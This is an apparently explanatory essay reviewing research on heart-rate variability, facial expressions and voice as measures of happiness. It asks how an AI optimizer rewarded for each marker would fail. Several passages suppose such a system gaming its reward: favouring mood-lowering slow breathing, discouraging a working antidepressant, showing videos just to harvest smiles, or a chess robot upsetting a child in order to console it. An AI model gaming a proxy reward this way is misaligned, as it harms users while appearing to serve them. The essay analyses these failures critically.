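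Bylsma and colleagues did find that people with higher HRV spent less time distracting themselves from their feelings or dwelling on bad ones, even after adjusting for age and antidepressant use. In one of two statistical models, higher HRV also went with less negative feeling, but the same model linked it to more symptoms of depression. Bylsma and colleagues attribute the depression result to overlap between the questions about depression and those about negative feeling. HRV probably has a weak connection with how people cope with bad moments, and little or none with how many good ones they have.

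The correlation between age and HRV was as strong as −0.53, so age accounted for up to 28% of the differences in HRV between people. Positive feeling accounted for at most about 0.5%. An AI that compared its users by HRV would therefore sort them far more by age than by positive feeling, and would tend to rate older users as doing badly.

A system could avoid this mistake by comparing each person only with themselves. Bylsma and colleagues cite an earlier study by Määttänen and colleagues that measured HRV in daily life and found that higher readings went with better feelings. Bylsma's team couldn't test this because they measured HRV only during a single laboratory visit.

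Longer recordings haven't settled the question. Shiga, Izumi and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective well-being and month-long LF/HF ratio among deskworkers*, used webcams to read the pulse of 169 Japanese office workers over four weeks, for an average of 82 hours per worker. Workers who gave lower ratings to their sense of purpose, competence and relationships had a higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency heart-rate variability (LF/HF). The ratio did not differ by how much positive or negative emotion workers felt.

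### Stress and readiness scores on wearables

Fitness trackers commonly combine HRV with resting heart rate and sleep into a "readiness" score. HRV strongly influences the score because it changes more from day to day than the other two. If a user's HRV has dropped overnight, the tracker may advise them to take it easy, even if they wake up full of energy.

Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, compared heart-rate variability (HRV) with what people said about their days. Thirty-nine adults wore a Whoop wristband for three months and answered ten true-or-false questions daily. The wristband calculated their average RMSSD, a measure of HRV, during sleep.

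| Daily answer | Average HRV if true (ms) | Average HRV if false (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Felt nervous or anxious | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Felt energized | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Felt motivated | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| Felt emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Felt recovered | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 |

The differences for stress and nervousness were small enough to be due to chance. HRV was higher on days when people felt stable or recovered, as the makers of readiness scores would expect, but lower on days when they felt energized or motivated. Ungaro and colleagues suggest that the sympathetic nervous system is more active in an energized state. If so, an AI that maximized HRV would tend to choose a quiet evening over an exciting one, even for someone who enjoyed the excitement more.

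Alcohol made by far the largest difference in the table. An AI could learn from these readings to discourage drinking, which would probably be good for its users' health, but it would learn almost nothing about which days they found stressful.

The study has serious weaknesses. It was small, and participants answered yes or no, so a slightly tense afternoon counted the same as a terrible one. PepsiCo funded it, and the researchers work for PepsiCo or its Gatorade Sports Science Institute, although the main results have no obvious commercial slant. The biggest problem is that the analysis pooled everyone's days without separating differences between people from changes in the same person.

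Pooling days from different people can create a false link between HRV and stress. Suppose one person always has an HRV of 90 ms and feels stressed on eight days out of ten, while another always has 40 ms and feels stressed on two. The stressed days then average 80 ms and the other days 50, although stress has no effect on either person's HRV. Pooling can also hide a real effect in the same way. A multilevel model, which compares each person's stressed days with their own other days, would have been a better test.

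A 2025 study by Hannon and colleagues reached a more favourable result. As Ungaro and colleagues describe it, participants measured their HRV each morning with a chest strap and kept a diary for 14 days. Higher HRV went with less stress, less fatigue and better sleep. The estimates were imprecise; for example, the one for stress was 0.35, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.61. The study was no larger than Ungaro's, with 424 observations, or about 30 people's worth. Morning chest-strap readings may track how people feel more closely than overnight averages do, so both results could be correct.

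HRV can also miss an improvement in how people feel. Ungaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which 13 students did yoga on the day before one test and studied quietly before another. Yoga lowered the stress they reported, but their HRV didn't reflect it. Wilkie and colleagues describe a trial in which "forest bathing", or spending time quietly among trees, improved positive emotion, but only 57% of participants had a rise in HRV. An AI that relied on HRV might have rejected the yoga and advised almost half of the participants in the second trial against forest bathing.

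Endurance athletes have used HRV for longer than most people, because a fall in it can be a sign they need rest. In one trial that Ungaro and colleagues cite, runners who adjusted their training to their HRV gained a lot of aerobic power with less training than runners on a fixed plan. The trial had only 12 runners, though, and a later meta-analysis found no significant advantage for highly trained athletes. Aerobic power is a measure of fitness, so neither result is evidence of how the athletes felt.

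Overtraining makes HRV harder to interpret. An overtrained athlete performs worse for weeks or months despite resting, and often feels exhausted and low. Studies have found lower, unchanged and higher HRV in athletes who were overtrained or close to it. In some endurance athletes, vagal activity seems to increase as fatigue builds, so the resting heart rate falls and HRV rises. A tracker could then give its highest readiness scores to an athlete who is exhausted and reluctant to train.

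### Slow breathing

A phone app could raise someone's HRV within a minute by prompting them to breathe slowly, but they might not feel any better. Tanzmeister and colleagues tested this by assigning each of 101 amateur singers to one of four five-minute activities. One group breathed at six breaths a minute, following a bar on a screen. Another sang a slow tune that produced the same breathing rate. A third sang "Go Down Moses" with no set breathing pattern, and a fourth listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*.

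| Activity | Low-frequency HRV | Positive feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing | Rose about ninefold | Fell |
| Slow singing | Rose about fivefold | Rose |
| Ordinary singing | No reliable change | Rose |
| Listening to an audiobook | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Singing improved people's mood whether or not it raised their HRV. Slow breathing produced the largest rise in HRV but worsened mood by 0.64 standard deviations. An AI choosing among the four activities by low-frequency HRV would have picked slow breathing, the only one after which positive feeling fell. High-frequency HRV would have been no more useful, because it didn't change reliably in any group.

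The fall in mood may be partly due to the questionnaire's wording. It counted feeling "active" as positive, so someone who became pleasantly drowsy could score lower without feeling worse. But negative feelings, such as being nervous, fell no further with slow breathing than with the other activities, so there is no sign that it made people calmer. The volunteers also sang as a hobby, and people who hate singing in front of strangers might have reacted differently.

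Next, the singers were filmed while they repeatedly subtracted 13 from 6,233, starting again after every mistake. Breathing slowly beforehand did not reliably protect them from the stress. During the task, their negative feelings rose sharply, and their low-frequency HRV rose 0.45 standard deviations above its starting level. Speaking changes breathing, so answering aloud could explain the rise in HRV. An AI that treated higher low-frequency HRV as a sign of calm would have recorded the most unpleasant part of the experiment as an improvement.

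Five minutes may be too short for slow breathing to help. *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing* (Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh, 2023) reports a much longer trial, in which 400 adults in the UK were asked to follow a recording for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. The recording set a pace of 5.5 breaths a minute for half of them and 12, which is within the normal resting range, for the rest. Both groups otherwise received the same instructions and had similar expectations of benefit.

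Stress fell by the same amount in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 42, the average fell from 15.7 to 12.7 with slow breathing and from 15.6 to 12.6 with the faster pace. Anxiety, depression and wellbeing also improved in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. Slow breathing may have lowered stress by about a point and a half more than the faster pace, but the published averages make a larger benefit unlikely. The results were similar when the comparison included only people who started with above-normal stress.

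Fincham and colleagues did not measure HRV, so the trial provides no direct evidence that it rose more in the slow group. It very probably did during the sessions, since breathing rate has a strong effect on it. Participants did the exercise at home and reported practising on about 20 of the 28 days, so some may have practised less than they claimed or breathed at the wrong pace.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same team found that breathing exercises reduced stress by about a third of a standard deviation compared with doing no breathing exercise. The new trial suggests that much of this benefit comes from something other than slow breathing. Expecting to feel better could help, as could ten quiet minutes a day. People also tend to join studies when they are feeling worse than usual, so many would have improved anyway. Fincham and colleagues say that 12 breaths a minute may itself have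 been an effective treatment, perhaps because participants breathed deeply and through the nose. Even if it was, people could have had the same benefit without the extra rise in HRV.

Slow breathing has done better in some other trials. Fincham and colleagues describe one with 64 participants, in which 15 minutes of slow breathing before bed improved overnight vagal activity and how well people felt they had slept. The comparison group spent the time on social media, which may have made their sleep worse.

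### Biofeedback and its control groups

In HRV biofeedback, people breathe slowly while watching their heart rhythm on a screen, so that they can learn to make their heart rate vary more. This resembles a small-scale happiness optimizer, because people get a better score for changing a marker of calm. Goessl, Curtiss and Hofmann's 2017 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, is among the works most often cited for the view that this training reduces stress and anxiety.

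Some of the research is less convincing than the average suggests. *The Current Evidence Levels for Biofeedback and Neurofeedback Interventions in Treating Depression* describes a ten-week study of eight depressed patients. Their depression scores fell substantially. One measure of their HRV rose when they first improved, but then returned to its starting level. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to know how many of them would have recovered anyway.

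Panayotova and Velikova (2026), in *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, followed 47 medical students for about three months. Students who did biofeedback twice a week became substantially less stressed, anxious and depressed, and were more likely than the others to improve by at least 20%. But the differences between the groups narrowed by the end, so the training achieved less than the large fall within the biofeedback group suggests.

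A trial led by Mara Mather at the University of Southern California had a much better control group. *Changes in Negative Emotions Across Five Weeks of HRV Biofeedback Intervention* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the 106 younger and 59 older adults who completed the trial. For five weeks, participants practised twice a day for 10 to 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one ear. One group breathed slowly to increase the swings in heart rate. The other tried to keep their heart rate steady, for example by picturing the ocean or listening to music. People in both groups could earn $2 each time they beat a target score.

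The software gave the slow-breathing group a "coherence" score, which rose when a single rhythm dominated their heartbeat. For the other group, it subtracted the same score from ten and labeled the result "calmness", so a heart rhythm that scored high in one group would have scored low in the other.

In this randomized trial with daily practice and an active control group, resting low-frequency HRV rose in the group that increased the swings in their heart rate and fell in the group that reduced them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their self-rated emotions changed, so the trial dissociated low-frequency HRV from self-rated emotion.

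The other measures weaken the case against HRV as a sign of calm. Resting RMSSD and high-frequency HRV, which researchers consider better measures of vagal activity at normal breathing rates, did not differ between the groups either. Jung and colleagues point out that earlier studies in which biofeedback reduced depression had generally raised these measures too. The participants were also not particularly anxious or depressed at the start, so they had little room to improve.

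Jung and colleagues conclude that changes in resting HRV mediated the changes in negative emotion, meaning that the practice affected emotion by changing HRV. This is the trial's best support for using HRV as a target, but it doesn't establish that raising HRV improves mood. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a type of practice but could not randomly assign changes in resting HRV, so something else might have affected both HRV and mood. For example, better sleep during those five weeks might have raised a participant's HRV and improved their mood.

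### Drugs that change HRV

Drugs can change HRV without any practice. The clearest case is oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Wilkie and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dose of it raised resting HRV without changing mood. The experimenters thought the drug had made people readier for social contact, which might improve their lives later. An optimizer that measured HRV straight after the dose would receive its reward before any of that contact took place.

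Scopolamine, a drug for motion sickness, lowers HRV at ordinary doses by blocking the vagus nerve's signals to the heart. At low doses it raises HRV, apparently by increasing vagal activity. Cardiologists have tested low-dose skin patches in heart patients because low HRV predicts a higher risk of death, but a rise in HRV is no evidence that the patients felt better. The drug can also cause drowsiness, blurred vision and a dry mouth. Psychiatrists have tried it against depression, with mixed results, but any benefit could come from its direct action on the brain.

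Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart and often raise HRV, especially in people with heart disease. Part of the rise can come from the slower heartbeat alone. If a drug makes every interval in the earlier example 20% longer, RMSSD also rises by 20%, from about 61 to 73 ms, although the intervals vary no more relative to their average length. Trials in heart patients usually test whether these drugs improve survival and symptoms, and tiredness is a common side effect.

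Some antidepressants lower HRV. Tricyclics, an older group that includes amitriptyline, lower it most because they block the chemical through which the vagus acts on the heart. Newer antidepressants called SSRIs have a smaller effect, if any. In the study by Bylsma and colleagues, the 74 people taking SSRIs had slightly lower HRV than the other participants, but the difference was no longer reliable after adjustment for age and other factors.

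Tricyclic antidepressants relieve depression in many patients even though they lower heart-rate variability (HRV). The fall in HRV still matters to doctors, because these drugs can be dangerous for people with heart disease. But an AI that measured happiness by HRV would record a patient recovering on the tricyclic amitriptyline as getting worse, and would have a reason to recommend stopping the drug.

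## Facial expression as a measure of happiness

People read each other's moods from faces, and a phone camera can record smiles without interrupting anyone. An AI that measured happiness by facial expression, the first signal in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, would receive reward when people smiled. Smiles would be a good measure if happy people usually smiled and people who smiled were usually happy. Researchers have studied the first condition for decades but have much less evidence on the second.

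### How people and software code a face

Most researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units, each of which corresponds to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Coders train for many weeks, then note which action units appear in video and how strongly. The system describes only movement, as Barrett et al. (2019) explain in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. A coder who notes action unit 12 records that the corners of the lips went up, without claiming that the person is happy.

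| Action unit | Main muscle | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Corrugator supercilii | Brows lowered, as in a frown |
| 6 | Orbicularis oculi | Cheeks raised, with wrinkles at the outer corners of the eyes |
| 12 | Zygomaticus major | Corners of the lips pulled up |

A smile needs only action unit 12. When action unit 6 appears with it, researchers call the result a Duchenne smile, after the French neurologist who described it in 1862. Duchenne used electricity to contract individual facial muscles, so he could produce a smile in someone who had no reason to smile.

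Software learns to code faces from images that people have coded. According to Barrett et al., good programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time when the face was well lit and turned toward the camera. They did worse with everyday pictures. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images were less than 83% accurate. Their F1 scores, which fall when a program misses movements or reports ones that didn't happen, were below 0.65 out of 1.

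Newer software that looks only for smiles can do better. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues at Google, 2025) used a program that classified 90.8% of its test images correctly, with similar results for men and women and for light and dark skin. But about four in ten of those images showed a smile, and smiles are much rarer in ordinary life. If someone smiled in 50 of 1,000 video frames, and the program made mistakes equally often on smiling and unsmiling faces, it would detect about 45 of the 50 smiles and wrongly report a smile in about 87 other frames. The study used the program's estimate of how likely a smile was instead of counting smiles, which avoids a yes-or-no decision but doesn't remove the errors.

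### How often happy people smile

The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers try to make people feel something, ask them how they feel and film their faces. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) reviewed these experiments in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*. The experiments' results for amusement varied a great deal with what people were laughing at.

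| What happened to the participants | Smiled | Showed a Duchenne smile |
|---|---|---|
| Heard or read a single joke | 57% | 23% |
| Were tickled | 61% | 15% |
| Felt more amused than embarrassed while posing their faces | 82% | 36% |
| Saw an experimenter clowning | 100% | 100% |

Some people who didn't smile at a joke may not have found it funny. A better test is whether one person, over many jokes or a whole film, smiles more at the parts they find funnier. In the seven studies that tested this, the average correlation between amusement and smiling was between 0.56 and 0.73, much higher than any correlation researchers found between feeling and cortisol or heart-rate variability.

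The link is weaker for other pleasures. When people looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, activity in the smiling muscle correlated at about 0.3 with how pleasant they found each one. In another picture study, the correlation was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. The correlation was about 0.2 for sounds, 0.1 for words and 0.19 for happy scenes that people imagined.

These differences would matter to a system that chose between activities. In the example of 100 evenings, a correlation of 0.65 would let the system pick an evening about 1.6 standard deviations above average, whereas a correlation of 0.2 would let it pick one only 0.5 above. So it could be quite good at finding comedies that its users enjoy but poor at finding music they enjoy. It would also tend to choose comedy over music for people who like both equally, because comedy produces more smiles for the same amount of pleasure.

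Smiling also depends on social interaction. Barrett et al. describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of 55 winners showed a Duchenne smile, and all eight were interacting with someone when they smiled. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Facing an audience predicted a Duchenne smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combines the results of many experiments on six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted expression always appeared with the emotion, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expression averaged 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six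 emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, in a reply titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They pointed out that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in the field's earlier meta-analyses. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies of amusement, and studies that followed the same person over time, out of their main analysis of happiness. They expected the link to look stronger with those studies included.

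The objection about amusement seems right, given what Reisenzein and colleagues found. But a correlation that counts as large in psychology can still be small for an optimizer. With a correlation of 0.30, only 9% of the gain from searching for the biggest smiles would be a real gain in feeling. With the higher correlations for amusement, the share would be between a third and a half. Adding amusement to the average would also hide how weakly smiling correlates with other kinds of happiness.

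### How often people who smile are happy

An AI that infers happiness from smiles needs an estimate of how often smiling people are happy. This proportion can be low even if happy people smile a lot. Suppose someone is amused in 100 of 1,000 moments and smiles in 57 of those 100, the rate for jokes. If they also smile in a fifth of the other 900 moments, that adds 180 smiles, so they would be amused during only 57 of their 237 smiles, or about 24%.

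The figure of a fifth is an assumption, because nobody has good data on it. Barrett et al. found that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. People certainly smile often without being happy. *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, an article in Emotion Researcher, lists smiles from people who lose a game or feel embarrassed. People also smile to greet a neighbour or to soften a refusal.

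For a long time, the Duchenne smile seemed to solve this problem. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) described activity in the muscle around the eye as the best documented of five signs that a smile comes from enjoyment. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* recounts that Frank and Ekman thought most people could raise the corners of their lips at will, but only about 20% could deliberately control the action of this eye muscle (action unit 6). On that view, an AI could have ignored every smile that didn't involve the muscle.

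In some collections of smiles, action unit 6 distinguishes genuine smiles from posed ones well. In the set that *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* used, it appeared in 37 of 40 genuine smiles and only 7 of 40 posed ones. But it would be a poor sign of a genuine smile in a place where most smiles are polite. At these rates, if one smile in ten were genuine, only 37% of the smiles with action unit 6 would be genuine.

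Later research undermined the idea that a Duchenne smile shows real enjoyment. Many people can produce one on request. In one experiment, 32 people watched something amusing and also tried to fake amusement, and Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both conditions. Action unit 6, the cheek raise that marks a Duchenne smile, mostly distinguished strong smiles from weak ones. A broad smile pushes up the cheeks whether or not the person is enjoying anything, so a system that required Duchenne smiles would get bigger smiles but not necessarily more sincere ones.

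### Smiles averaged over many people

Smiles are more informative when a system averages them across people who had the same experience. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 videos. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling about it very accurately, although individuals' expressions varied a lot.

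Averaging helps because many of the other influences on a smile cancel out. Suppose everyone feels the same about a video, and each viewer's smile correlates with that feeling at 0.3. If the other influences are independent from one viewer to the next, the average smile of 20 viewers will correlate with it at about 0.8. This average would be useful for choosing a film for a cinema, but much less useful for finding out whether a particular person in the audience was miserable.

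Poh and colleagues took this approach much further. For a week, the phones of 233 American adults recorded eight-second clips while in use, producing 405,448 videos. The participants had agreed to general research, and the videos' original purpose was to measure heart rate. The participants didn't know that anyone would study their smiles, so they had no reason to smile for the camera.

People smiled least on Mondays and most on Sundays. This weekly pattern correlated at 0.92 with the happiness that a different group of Americans had reported in a national poll. The pattern of smiling over the course of a day correlated at 0.80 with the pattern of mood found in earlier research.

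The first correlation compares only seven averages, one for each day of the week, so many other things that rise at weekends, such as restaurant visits, would probably match the poll quite well too. More importantly, Poh and colleagues measured steps, sleep, screen time and exposure to light, but did not compare a person's smiles with that person's own reports of mood. The results are good evidence that groups smile more when they tend to be happier, but they don't show that individuals are happier on days when they smile more than usual.

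Participants could also delete clips before uploading them, and typically approved about 84%. If they deleted the ones in which they looked upset, the remaining clips would make them seem happier than they were.

People smiled slightly more on days when they walked more or spent time in brighter light. A system rewarded for smiles could therefore begin by suggesting a walk, which would be good for most users. But the phones recorded only during the ten minutes after someone unlocked the screen, and only while a face was visible. The system could get more reward by showing a funny video as soon as the user picked up the phone, and how the user felt after putting it down would not affect that reward.

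### Whether smiling makes people happier

The strongest argument for using smiles as a target is the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that people's expressions influence what they feel.

In the best-known test, from 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper had people rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding it between the teeth produces something like a smile, and holding it between the lips produces a pout, so participants could smile without realizing that the experiment was about smiling. Those with the pen between their teeth rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale than those with it between their lips.

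The result did not replicate. In their *Registered Replication Report*, Wagenmakers et al. (2016) combined 17 replications that all followed the same plan. The difference shrank to 0.03 points (95% confidence interval: −0.11 to 0.16). This interval rules out anything close to the original effect, at least for this way of producing a smile.

Other methods have done better. A later review of 136 studies found that facial expressions do change how people feel, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. WJCT's *The Science Of Smiles, Real And Fake* explains this to mean that if 100 people smiled, about seven might feel happier than if they hadn't. The effects varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular way of getting people to smile works.

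Researchers who disagreed about facial feedback then designed a joint experiment to find the conditions in which it was most likely to appear. They published their plan in advance and tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. One group copied photographs of smiling actors, another moved particular parts of their faces as instructed, and a third held a pen in their teeth. Only some participants looked at pleasant pictures while they smiled, so the experiment could test whether smiling can start happiness as well as strengthen it.

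Copying a smile and following the instructions both made people feel happier, with or without the pictures. The evidence for the pen was less conclusive, perhaps because holding it in the mouth imitates a smile too poorly to have much effect. People who deliberately smile may also expect to feel happier, and that expectation may explain part of the effect. Either way, deliberate smiling made people feel better, so an outside intervention that increases smiling can also change how people feel.

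The benefit is still small compared with the change in the marker. Going from a neutral face to a full smile moves the reading about as far as it can go, but raises happiness by perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation. These experiments also measure how people feel during or just after a brief pose, so they give no reason to think that the fiftieth smile of the day helps as much as the first, or that the benefit lasts until the evening.

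### Botulinum toxin in the face

Drugs can change expression for much longer. Botulinum toxin, best known by the brand name Botox, blocks the signals that make a muscle contract, usually for three or four months. Doctors inject it between the eyebrows to smooth frown lines, which also makes it hard to produce action unit 4.

Psychiatrists have tried the same injections as a treatment for depression, on the theory that people who can't frown will get less negative feedback from their faces. In several small trials, treated patients reportedly improved much more than those given a placebo. If these results are right, removing an outward sign of unhappiness can relieve the unhappiness itself.

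The reported benefits are much larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, so facial feedback seems unlikely to explain all of them. Blinding is also a problem, because patients can check in a mirror whether they can still frown. Those who can't will know they received the real drug and may expect to get better, while those who can may be disappointed. Both reactions would widen the gap between the groups. Some patients may also feel better because they like how they look, or because other people respond more warmly to a face that isn't frowning.

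Even if the injections do treat depression, the absence of a frown wouldn't show which patients they had helped, because a patient who became suicidal would have as smooth a forehead as one who recovered. In either case, a system rewarded for fewer frowns would get several months of reward from one appointment, which makes the injections the closest thing in ordinary medicine to Bostrom's frozen smiles.

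Injections at the outer corners of the eyes smooth crow's feet by weakening the muscle behind action unit 6, so the person can still smile but may no longer produce a full Duchenne smile. Software that looks for Duchenne smiles could then record a fall in happiness even if the person is as happy as before. If facial feedback matters, the weaker smile might also slightly reduce the person's enjoyment. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* (2021) compared photographs of patients' smiles before and after this treatment, but the smiles were posed, so the comparison can't show how the treatment affects spontaneous ones.

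### Laughter without amusement

Some neurological conditions make people laugh when they don't find anything funny. In pseudobulbar affect, brain damage weakens control over laughing and crying. The condition can follow a stroke or head injury, and also occurs in multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. Someone who has it may burst out laughing at bad news, or laugh at a mild joke and be unable to stop. Many find the episodes distressing and avoid company because of them.

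Gelastic seizures are epileptic seizures in which the person laughs. They often result from a small growth in the hypothalamus. Some people feel amused during a seizure, but many feel nothing pleasant, and some are frightened.

Both conditions are rare, but, like tetanus, they could mislead a system that searched a large population for the most extreme readings. Medication can reduce episodes of pseudobulbar affect, and surgery sometimes stops gelastic seizures, but a system that counted laughter as happiness would record a successful treatment as a loss of happiness.

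### Systems that learn from faces

Engineers have already built small systems that learn from facial expressions. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) used one to control a simulated gripper, with an artificial arm in mind. The system had to choose a suitable grip for each object. If it chose badly, the user could press a button that gave it a negative reward and sent it back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the system learned which expressions tended to come before a button press.

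Veeriah and colleagues compared this with a system that couldn't see the user's face. In the hardest version of the task, where every object was new, the user had to press the button about 137 times over 15 objects with face valuing and about 624 times without it. The face-valuing system had learned to keep changing its grip until the user looked pleased, and only then to move forward. In the simplest version, with two grips, the system without the camera did better.

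The smile in this experiment was more like a thumbs-up than a sign of happiness. The only user had been trained for the task and told to make simple, repeatable expressions. Veeriah and colleagues measured how long the task took and how often the user pressed the button, but did not measure mood. Their design still has one advantage over Hibbard's, because the reward came from the button and the face was only a clue to it. If the user had started to smile at bad grips while still pressing the button, the system could have learned to treat those smiles as a bad sign.

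*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a computer player of a Mario game. Visitors pressed keys to reward or punish the player while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their faces would train it too, with happy expressions counting as reward and sad ones as punishment. Only the key presses actually trained the player, because software couldn't yet read faces accurately enough in a busy museum.

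The visitors exaggerated their expressions if they thought these counted, which made it easier for software to predict from their faces which key they had pressed. Competition between visitors had a similar effect. In a later simulation, Li and colleagues found that a player could learn from these predictions alone.

Exaggeration helped here because the visitors wanted the player to understand them, and their faces and keypresses expressed the same opinion. It would be a problem for a system meant to measure how they felt. The visitors changed their expressions as soon as they heard that a machine would use those expressions, before any machine had tried to make them smile. Li and colleagues judged the faces against the keypresses, and a keypress meant that the visitor approved of a move in a game.

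Li and colleagues also describe two earlier robots that come closer to a happiness optimizer, since their reward came partly from how children seemed to feel. One was a tutor that 34 preschool children used over two months. Software estimated from each child's face how positive and engaged the child was, and the robot learned which ways of motivating that child raised the combined score. The other played chess with children and tried to respond with empathy. Its reward was the change in a child's apparent mood after it responded, estimated from the child's appearance and the state of the game.

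The chess robot's reward, as Li and colleagues describe it, depends on how the child's mood changes around an empathic response, and the robot's chess moves don't seem to count. A child who has just lost a queen has more room to cheer up than one who is winning, so a more capable robot could earn more reward by playing harshly and then consoling the child. The actual robot chose among responses by simple trial and error, so it probably couldn't have planned this. Scoring the child's mood throughout the game would remove most of the incentive.

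Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the same idea to a program that draws sketches. They recorded people's faces as they looked at its drawings, then trained the program to produce drawings that it predicted would get more positive expressions. The program can affect viewers only through its drawings, which limits the harm it could do. If its drawings get more smiles, the most likely reason is that people enjoy them.

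The smartphone study by Poh and colleagues may be a better guide to future systems. Their system did not try to make anyone smile, but they hope this kind of monitoring will lead to personalized interventions that help people live happier lives. They also warn that others could use it for surveillance or manipulation. Such an app would have far more ways to influence people than a sketching program, and much more data on what makes each person smile.

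### Smiling at work

Many employers already treat smiles as a target. In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labor for managing feelings as part of a job, with flight attendants as her main example. Researchers distinguish surface acting, in which a worker shows the expected emotion without feeling it, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel it.

Surface acting, such as smiling at customers without feeling happy, is an everyday example of producing a sign of happiness directly. Studies have repeatedly found that people who do more of it are more exhausted and under more strain. The link is weaker for deep acting, in which people try to feel the emotion they show. Most of these studies are correlational, so they can't establish that fake smiling causes exhaustion. Exhausted workers may fake more smiles because they have fewer real ones, and rude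 customers could cause both the exhaustion and the faking.

These results do not necessarily contradict the experiments in which posing a smile made people happier, because the situations are very different. A volunteer in a laboratory smiles briefly and has nothing to hide, while a cashier may have to smile for eight hours, including at people who insult her, and suppress what she feels. That strain could easily cancel a small lift in mood from the smile itself. An employer who wanted to use smiles as a target would need evidence from workplaces, where the correlations so far are in the opposite direction.

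Some employers have automated the demand that staff smile. In 2021 news outlets reported that a Canon office in Beijing had installed cameras that let staff into rooms only if they smiled. In 2024 the Japanese supermarket company Aeon announced a system that scores employees' smiles and greetings. Almost anyone can smile briefly at a door on a bad day. Aeon's system also assesses the voice, but workers can fake a friendly greeting too. Neither system can detect whether the work has made someone happier or more tired, so an employer would have to ask the staff separately, preferably in a way that doesn't affect their pay.

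Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies to systems that rely on biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The content of what someone writes isn't biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover software that judges employees' moods from the words in their emails.

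The guidelines interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly. Employers may not use it to justify general stress monitoring, and software for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains illegal even if the employer wants to help them. A workplace happiness optimizer that inferred feelings from faces would therefore be illegal in the EU, though the same system in a private wellness app would fall outside this particular ban.

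Smile scoring is a harder case because the Act does not count detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, as inferring an emotion unless the system uses the expression to make that inference. A shop could argue that it scores smiles as part of customer service and draws no conclusion about how its staff feel. If that argument succeeded, the ban would not cover software that only told a cashier to smile more, though it would still cover software that inferred whether she was unhappy.

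## Emotion read from the voice

A phone can record speech all day, even in a pocket, where its camera can't see. An AI that measured happiness by voice would receive reward when people sounded cheerful. But most emotion software learns from listeners' judgments of a recorded speaker's mood, so it can be good at predicting how someone sounds to others and still be poor at predicting how that person feels.

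### From sound to an emotion label

When someone speaks, the vocal folds in the throat vibrate, and the speed of the vibration sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the throat, mouth and lips, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Smiling changes the sound by altering the shape and length of this passage. Software measures pitch, loudness, talking speed and voice quality, such as whether the voice is clear or breathy.

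Traditional programs summarize each recording as a list of numbers, such as the average pitch and how much the pitch varied. *Voice analyses using smartphone-based data in patients with bipolar disorder* used a free toolkit that calculated 6,552 such numbers for every phone call. In newer systems, a neural network trained on a large amount of speech produces its own numerical description of the recording.

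Engineers then train a model on recordings that already have emotion labels. Some labels are categories, such as anger. Others are positions on scales of valence, from negative to positive, and activation, from calm to excited. The model learns which sound patterns tend to go with which labels and uses them to label new recordings.

Tone of voice conveys activation better than valence. People often speak louder and at a higher pitch both when they are delighted and when they are furious. An AI rewarded for lively voices could therefore receive a high reward during a family argument.

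Many training recordings come from actors, because engineers can ask an actor to sound angry and label the recording accordingly. But actors can make emotions unusually easy to hear. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), people recognized the intended emotion in 88% of scripted lines that actors performed at high intensity and 69% of those at low intensity. Someone mildly pleased with lunch probably sounds more like the low-intensity lines, if the pleasure is audible at all.

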